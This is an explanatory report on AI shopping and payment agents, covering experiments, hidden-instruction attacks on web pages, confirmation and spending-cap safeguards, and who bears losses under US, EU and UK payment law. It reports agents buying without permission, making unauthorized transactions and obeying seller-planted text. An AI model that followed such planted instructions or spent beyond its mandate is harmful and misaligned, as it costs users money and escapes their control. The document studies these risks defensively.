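The best-known experiments date from 2025 and used models that companies have since replaced. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for restaurants and contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements.

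Every model tested chose the first offer it received 60 to 100 percent of the time, so a business gained more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

Allouah and colleagues used a mock store that showed eight products at a time. They randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and badges to measure the effect of each. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made the agent about five times as likely to choose it. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference.

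Sellers could exploit these habits. In the same study, a second AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average, although three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect.

Tests from late 2026 show much better results for some models. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each. The agents used small amounts of a digital currency tied to the dollar to buy financial data from simulated sellers. Some sellers asked for payment twice, charged more than their listed price or delivered the wrong data. Three models, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, made no payment or budget errors and failed only one task each.

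GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, while its smaller relative, GPT-6 Luna, passed two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed only seven of them despite passing every task in the group that tested budgeting, so an agent that respects a spending limit may still be easy to cheat. Across all the models, agents paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked again for money already paid.

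The pass rate does not directly measure how much money users lose. In one task, a seller demanded another tenth of a cent for a document that the agent had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused and bought the same document elsewhere for one cent, which counted as a pass. Sonnet 5.5 paid the duplicate charge and failed, although it spent less. Refusing is still the better habit when the charge is $600. Each model attempted each task only once, and BlockRun, which employs Chen and colleagues, tested the models through a gateway that it runs.

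In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked fifteen people to read descriptions of shoppers and possible purchases, imagine themselves as the shopper, and choose among "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". They then gave sixteen AI models the same kinds of decisions. The models often bought on their own when the people would not have allowed it, even when the models had noted that important product information was missing.

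Shimizu and colleagues also changed only the seller, from an established one to one with no ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro then never bought without asking, while the models most prone to overreach still bought at least 93 percent of the time. The human answers came from role-play, and two of the fifteen participants were study authors. Real users may be stricter with their own money, or more relaxed about a $12 purchase.

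### Hidden instructions on web pages

A signed mandate does not stop a seller from manipulating the agent's choice of product. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and AP2, Google's payment protocol, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a seller hid instructions in a product description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. Without the hidden text, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first.

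The mandates remained valid because AP2's signatures protect an order only after the agent has put it together. Debi and colleagues measured rankings, not completed purchases. In the version they tested, the user still had to approve the cart, so the attack would cost her money only if she failed to notice the wrong shoes.

AP2's current version also lets an agent buy while the user is away. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, identified 48 threats to it and rated eight high-risk in at least one type of system. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight on their own test system, because no complete public system was available.

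Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Willison (2025) reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 23.6 percent of 123 test cases before the company added safeguards. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5.

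OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives a Gray Swan result. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies may not have used the same attacks, so their figures do not show which model is safer.

Attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. According to VentureBeat, a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026 covered attacks on a model operating a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Criminals can also spread their attempts across many users. If hidden text on web pages fooled an agent once in every 1,000 visits, a million visits to those pages would produce about 1,000 successful attacks.

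### Asking the user to confirm

Providers' main defense is to have the agent ask before it spends money. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with deliberately confusing tasks. Without instructions on when to seek approval, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0 percent of the relevant tests. With the instructions, which are included by default, the rate fell to 7.4 percent. For GPT-6 Astra, the better model, it fell from 6.8 to 4.3 percent, a reduction of only about a third.

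These figures measure whether the model checks with the user, but they don't measure whether the user notices a mistake. There is little direct evidence on how often people approve purchases out of habit. Yan's experiment comes closest, but some participants may have approved out-of-scope actions because they liked the idea, and 18 actions are too few to show how months of routine approvals affect attention.

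The confirmation screen must also show the correct total. If Operator had asked Fowler to approve the eggs, it might have shown him $19.68 instead of the actual total of $31.43. Ordinary software should take the total from the shop's checkout data, not from the model's summary.

Even a careful user will miss some errors. Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a year and gets 2 percent of them wrong, and the user reviews every purchase and catches half the errors. These rates are only illustrative:

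- 200 purchases × 2% = 4 wrong purchases
- 4 wrong purchases × 50% = 2 caught
- 4 − 2 = 2 errors remain

She has answered 200 questions to stop two mistakes. If habit reduces her success to one error in four, three wrong purchases get through.

Suppose instead that the agent asks only about the 20 riskiest purchases, such as those from new sellers or at unusual prices, and that these include three of the four errors. If she pays more attention because there are fewer questions, she might catch two of the three. Two errors still remain, but she has answered a tenth as many questions.

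Choosing the right 20 is difficult. Shimizu and colleagues trained a simple program on 30 to 40 of a person's decisions about when an agent may buy. It then predicted that person's other decisions with a median score of 0.79, ranging from 0.61 to 0.93. What it learned did not transfer between clothes and hotels. The program is promising for deciding when to ask about cheap purchases, but it is too unreliable to decide alone whether to buy a $600 ticket.

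### Safeguards outside the model

A card issuer, a bank or separate software can enforce a limit even if the model fails to detect a problem. The following table compares five such safeguards.

| Safeguard | Unclear instruction | Model error | Manipulation | Provider's interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard spending cap | Stops purchases above the cap | Stops purchases above the cap | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
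| Single-use card number | Little help | Stops a second payment | Stops a repeat charge | Little help |
| Approved-shop list | Stops purchases from other shops | Stops purchases from other shops | Stops unknown sellers, but not bad listings in approved shops | Helps if the user writes the list |
| Delayed payment | Helps if the user checks in time | Helps if the user checks in time | Helps if the problem is visible | Helps if she compares prices elsewhere |
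| Undo period | Reverses the purchase if she notices | Reverses the purchase if she notices | Helps if the seller honors it | Helps if she finds the better offer in time |

A spending cap is the most dependable of these because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing a problem. A $20 cap would have stopped the $31.43 egg order. But a cap has to be high enough to cover the intended purchase, so a $600 cap on a flight would not have stopped the overpriced $599 fare.

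A single-use card number works for only one payment. It would have blocked many of the duplicate charges in Chen and colleagues' tests if the agents had been paying by card. It offers no protection if the agent can create a new number whenever a payment fails, so the user or the card issuer should control when the agent gets one.

A list of approved shops would not have protected Fowler, who had given Operator access to Instacart himself. Such a list is also weaker on a marketplace where thousands of sellers share one website. Blackburn and colleagues propose requiring a person's approval when a payment goes to a new payee or a changed destination, has a higher value, or uses an irreversible method. These triggers would catch some cases that the list misses.

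With delayed payment, the agent places an order now and the money moves later, perhaps after an hour. The system should check the agent's authority again just before payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) tested this second check in simulated trading. If conditions changed and the agent's limits tightened while an order was waiting, the system rejected the old approval. Delay suits a standing order for coffee better than a flight booking, because the fare may rise while the user decides.

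An undo period avoids that problem by securing the price first. For flights to or from the United States booked at least a week before departure, federal rules require airlines either to hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. The user can then inspect the ticket, including the connection that she forgot to address in her mandate. But canceling does not take back the passport number that the agent gave the airline, and some purchases, such as eggs, can rarely be returned.

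Delay and undo both depend on the user learning about the purchase. The alert should come from the user's bank or card issuer, because a provider that steers purchases has little reason to point them out. Fowler's card app alerted him and gave the correct figure, which Operator had got wrong.

Ordinary software can also check for the most common tricks. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing each charge with earlier receipts and each quote with the seller's listed price. In their tests, sellers' traps worked 141 times, and 112 of those involved repeat charges or above-list prices. Running both checks in software before releasing payment would help weak models most. The checks would not catch a provider that favors an expensive seller charging its normal price.

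These checks are much less useful if the agent can bypass them. Zhou and Zhang describe one solution, in which separate software holds the payment credentials. The user approves an exact operation, and the software carries out only that operation. A hidden instruction might still cause the agent to request a different purchase, but the agent would have no card number to pay with.

The simplest safeguard for Fowler's errand would have been to remove his saved cards from the grocery accounts before giving Operator access. Operator could still have searched for eggs and compared prices, but it would have had to stop at the checkout.

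## Who bears the loss

When these safeguards fail, somebody has to absorb the loss, and in the United States that depends heavily on how the agent paid. Suppose a user lets her AI agent spend up to $600 on a flight, but $1,200 leaves her account. This could happen in at least four ways:

1. The agent ignores the limit and buys a nonrefundable $1,200 ticket.
2. Hidden text on a travel page tells the agent to pay $1,200 to a fake airline, and it does.
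3. A thief steals her login details from the agent's provider and takes $1,200.
4. She withdraws the agent's access on Monday, but it buys the $1,200 ticket on Tuesday.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, limit what a consumer can lose through an unauthorized transfer. A transfer is unauthorized if someone else starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person her card, password or other means of access, the transfer counts as unauthorized only if she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

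The official commentary on Regulation E applies this exception to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, and makes the consumer fully liable. Goodwin treats an AI agent the same way, so the user would bear the whole $1,200 if her agent ignored its limit. The commentary's examples are all people, as 송 (2026) points out in the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. Courts and regulators do not appear to have tested the rule on software.

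That gap probably won't help her. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, but the bank could answer that she made the payment herself with a tool, or that she gave her login to the provider, which is an organization. She has a better argument if the bank agreed to enforce the $600 limit, for example in an access token it issued. Paying $1,200 would then arguably be the bank's error, which Regulation E would require it to correct.

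The fake airline is a harder case. Regulation E protects a consumer when a criminal tricks her into revealing her password and then uses it, but generally not when he tricks her into sending the money herself. The user could argue that the criminal made this transfer by controlling her agent. But he never obtained her login, and her agent, which had the login, sent the money, so the bank's position looks stronger under the regulation's current wording.

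The thief who robs the provider is different, because the user never gave him her login. His transfers are unauthorized, and her share of the loss depends on how quickly she tells the bank:

| When she tells the bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus any later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented |

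Suppose the thief takes $300 before she learns of the theft on a Monday, and the other $900 that Friday. If she calls the bank by Wednesday, she loses at most $50. If she waits until the following Monday, she can lose $500 and the bank loses the other $700. To hold her to more than $50, the bank must show that an earlier call would have stopped Friday's transfer. It cannot charge her more for being careless, even if she wrote her PIN on her debit card.

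In the fourth case, the bank bears the loss if the user told it on Monday that the agent was no longer allowed to make transfers. Pressing "stop" in the provider's app does not notify the bank, so she should press it and tell the bank herself. If she plans to dispute Tuesday's ticket, she should not fly on it, because she would then be benefiting from the purchase.

The bank has 10 business days to investigate, or usually up to 45 days if it temporarily returns the money. If the dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorized.

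### Credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit a consumer's loss from unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. But they count a purchase as authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A purchase can therefore count as authorized if the consumer's conduct led the seller to reasonably believe that the person had authority to make it.

In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its fuel card for some flights but not for charters. He charged about $89,000 of charter fuel to it anyway. A federal appeals court held the company liable because sellers had no reason to know about the restriction. An airline that sells a $1,200 ticket to an AI agent with a saved card is in a similar position to those fuel sellers. Under Regulation Z's commentary, a cardholder who lets another person use her card is also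 liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave, until she notifies the card issuer.

The fake airline cannot claim that it reasonably believed the agent had authority, because it planted the instruction. The user also has a simpler remedy under Regulation Z, which lets her dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that were not delivered as agreed. She generally has to write to the issuer within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the charge.

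This right is less useful against the real airline, which delivered the ticket the agent ordered. Regulation Z refers to acceptance by the consumer "or the consumer's designated agent", and the airline would argue that the AI agent accepted the ticket for her. It is unclear whether software can do that. Someone who merely regrets a purchase she accepted cannot use this rule to return it.

### Business payments and wires

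Suppose the user runs a small design business, and her AI agent sends the $1,200 from the business's bank account. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, lets a bank and its business customer agree on a security procedure, such as a one-time code for every payment and a phone call for each new payee. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the business even if nobody authorized it.

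Citi (2026) has its online customers agree that its procedures are "commercially reasonable and appropriate for you". If this is disputed, a judge can still consider the customer's size, its usual payments and the other procedures the bank offered. Citi also warns in the agreement that the procedures do not check for mistakes in an instruction. If the payee's name and account number do not match, the receiving bank may pay whoever holds the numbered account.

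A business can avoid liability for a thief's payment if it proves that the thief did not get access through someone it trusted with payments or from a source it controlled. If the thief broke into the agent's provider, the business and the bank could argue about whether the business controlled that source. The bank must follow a written instruction from the business to stop accepting the agent's payments if it arrives in time for the bank to act.

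Article 4A also covers most consumer wires. But in January 2025, a federal judge let New York's attorney general pursue a claim that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers part of a consumer's online wire from Citibank. The bank appealed.

This table shows the likely results for the $1,200 under each set of rules:

| What happened | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card | Business payment |
|---|---|---|---|
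| The agent exceeded its limit | User pays. Settled for human helpers, untested for software | User probably pays. Disputed | Business pays if the bank followed the procedure. Largely settled |
| A fake airline manipulated the agent | User probably pays. Disputed | User should recover, since no ticket arrived. Largely settled | Business pays if the bank followed the procedure. Largely settled |
| A thief stole the login or card details | Bank pays all but $50 or $500 if she reports it in time. Settled by statute, but Citi's terms disagree | User pays at most $50. Settled | Business pays unless it proves the theft came from outside. Disputed if the provider leaked the login |
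| The user had told the bank or issuer to stop the agent | Bank pays. Settled | User does not pay. Largely settled | Bank pays if it had time to act. Largely settled |

Goodwin calls the allocation of losses between users and financial institutions "sufficiently clear". That is too confident about manipulation but right about most other cases.

### The banks' new terms

Several large banks added provisions on AI agents to their terms in November 2026, after restricting agents' access in October. Citi's agreement now cautions customers against using third-party agents. If a customer uses one anyway, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". The same applies to actions by anyone who uses the customer's login details after they are "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed". Citi accepts no duty to check whether a payment conflicts with the customer's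 instructions to the agent.

The definition of an AI agent is broad enough that it could cover a password manager, since it includes software that takes "non-autonomous action" at a customer's instruction. The section does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

An earlier, undated version of the terms, Citi's *TERMS & CONDITIONS*, already treated any access with valid login codes as "duly authorized". The November section applies that rule to AI agents and states that it includes leaks.

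Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24. Requests made through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", according to the bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Under the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer already authorized all of a human representative's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend". 송 reports that the November version counts AI agents as representatives.

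PNC changed its terms on November 18, according to 송, and Citizens e-mailed customers that week to warn them that they are responsible for everything an AI assistant does. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October. A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their login details.

### Can a bank's terms override the law?

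The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids any agreement with a consumer that "constitutes a waiver of any right conferred" by the act, so a bank cannot make a transfer authorized just by calling it authorized. Authorization under the act depends on whether the person who made the transfer had actual authority or had received access from the consumer.

Citi's term on agents that exceed their authority mostly passes this test, because Regulation E's commentary already treats human helpers the same way. The term also makes an exception where "applicable law" provides otherwise.

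The term on leaked logins is much weaker. A customer who gives her password to a provider has not given it to the hacker who steals it, and Regulation E does not let a bank increase her liability for carelessness. The term also lacks the exception for applicable law. In 2021 guidance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a bank's agreement cannot remove Regulation E's protection because a consumer shared her account information with a third party. The guidance does not bind courts, but it follows the act closely.

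Citi's best argument applies when an agent passes on a customer's login. If a customer allows her travel agent program to hire a hotel specialist, a court might decide that she indirectly gave the specialist access too, but that reasoning doesn't extend to a criminal who gets hold of a login the agent lost.

Wells Fargo's May agreement treats a representative's transactions as authorized until the bank has had a "reasonable opportunity" to act on the customer's notice, unless the law provides otherwise. For consumer transfers, the act ends that authorization when the customer notifies the bank, and it does not mention extra time for the bank to respond. A court might still allow a bank a few minutes to block an agent, but not a few days.

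Citi's agreement also covers sole proprietors and some small businesses, but the act's ban on waivers does not apply to their business accounts. Article 4A limits how far a bank can change the article's rules by contract, but those rules protect these businesses much less than the act's would.

Even an unenforceable term can cost customers money. A customer who reads that she is responsible for leaks may not report a theft, and the legal limit on her loss rises if she waits. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (December 7, 2026) reports that regulators are examining these liability policies, including whether banks are treating customers unfairly. A public statement that the 2021 answer applies to AI agents would quickly resolve the most serious uncertainty.

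### Claims against the provider

A user who cannot recover her loss from her bank can try to recover it from the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin considers this the larger unsettled risk, because no statute specifically covers who pays when an AI agent exceeds its authority. The result depends on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

If the provider promised that its agent would respect spending limits, it broke that promise when the agent bought the $1,200 ticket. She could sue for breach of contract, and perhaps for misleading advertising. A negligence claim is harder, because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses when one party to a contract sues the other for negligence.

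Her loss might also be less than $1,200. If she takes the flight, the provider can argue that she was willing to pay $600 and is only $600 worse off. If the ticket is useless to her, she has a good claim for the whole price.

The provider's terms may reduce that amount or require arbitration. If she pays $20 a month and the terms limit damages to a year's fees, she could recover at most $240 unless a court refused to enforce the limit. A signed mandate and a saved log make her case easier to prove, but they do not raise the limit.

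Visa's rules may help her with the evidence. Goodwin explains that Visa requires registered providers to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records of each transaction. A provider that follows these rules will probably avoid penalties from the network, but its customers can still sue.

Regulation E may also apply to some providers. A company that lets consumers make transfers from their accounts at another bank must itself follow most of the regulation if it has no agreement with that bank. This rule might cover the provider of an AI agent that moves money with a customer's bank password. The provider would then have to investigate reports of unauthorized transfers and refund them within the usual limits. The rule would help most after a theft, since the exception for access that the customer furnished would still apply.

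### What merchants risk

When a cardholder wins a dispute, the issuer usually recovers the money from the merchant through a chargeback. The airline then loses the $1,200, and it can't resell the seat if the flight has already left. Goodwin warns that merchants with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose the ability to accept cards.

AI agents may increase these disputes because they let people buy without much thought. A customer who dislikes what her agent chose may be tempted to claim that she never accepted it. Large merchants can negotiate contracts that make the provider cover such losses, but a small shop usually lacks the bargaining power.

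Merchants can protect themselves by making sure the user sees important terms before the agent pays. A message telling the user that the $1,200 ticket is nonrefundable might prevent the dispute. An airline that receives the user's signed mandate should refuse any order outside the limits it can see.

### Refunds in the EU and Britain

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose up to €50 if somebody misused her lost or stolen login, or the full amount if she was grossly negligent. The bank cannot prove that she authorized a payment merely by showing that someone used her login. British rules are similar, with a £35 limit.

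Under the directive, if a licensed payment initiation company starts an unauthorized payment, the customer's bank refunds her first and then recovers the money from the company if it was at fault. A customer whose AI agent works through such a company does not have to find out who caused the error before getting her money back. If she gives her password to an unlicensed agent instead, the bank has a stronger argument that she was grossly negligent.

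Britain goes further for people whom criminals trick into sending money. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse them for domestic bank transfers of up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, and a bank may deduct up to £100 from each claim. The rules assume that a criminal deceived the customer, so a bank could argue that she does not qualify if hidden text deceived her AI agent while she was asleep.

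The EU's planned payments regulation would require refunds in some cases where a criminal impersonates the customer's bank. It includes a transition period, so the existing directive still governs refunds in December 2026.

### Who should pay?

Some American companies have already assigned the loss differently. Customers of the broker Robinhood assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to Pape. In return, Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account and lets the customer set firm spending limits and stop the agent with one tap. American Express is extending its purchase protection to transactions by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*.

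Making users pay for losses encourages them to set low limits and read their alerts. Robinhood's tools make that rule more reasonable than Citi's, because a customer who puts $500 in the separate account knows the most she can lose. But she cannot test a model for hidden weaknesses or fix them. If she bears every loss, the provider has little reason beyond its reputation to spend money on safety.

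Making a provider pay for its agent's errors gives it a reason to find and fix flaws, and a single fix can protect thousands of users. But users would have less reason to give clear instructions, and some would blame the agent for purchases they regret. Small developers might also be unable to afford the risk.

Banks are good at spotting suspicious payments, but they do not control the agents. If they had to cover every mistake, they would probably block more agents. Albu reports that Bank of America is already limiting them while it works out who is liable.

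Insurance could spread the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that one purchase in 10,000 goes wrong and the average loss is $300. Covering the losses would then cost three cents per purchase before the insurer's expenses. The main danger, which this average does not reflect, is that a faulty update to a popular model could cause the same error in a million accounts on one day. Such losses are much harder to insure than scattered mistakes. An insurer would probably limit its total payout and could charge less to providers whose agents cannot exceed a spending cap.

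A shared rule could divide losses according to the mandate. The user would bear bad choices within her recorded limits, and the provider would pay when its agent exceeded them. On the $1,200 ticket, the provider would refund the full price if the user canceled promptly, or the extra $600 if she chose to fly. Banks would keep their existing responsibility for theft but could recover losses from a provider that leaked the login. If someone manipulated the agent, the provider should pay first and then pursue the criminal or a careless merchant, because the user usually cannot identify either.

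This arrangement would work only if the provider could not write the mandate to suit itself. Permission to "buy whatever seems best" would put almost every mistake within the user's limits. The law could treat a missing spending cap as the provider's fault, since the provider designs the screen where the user would set it.
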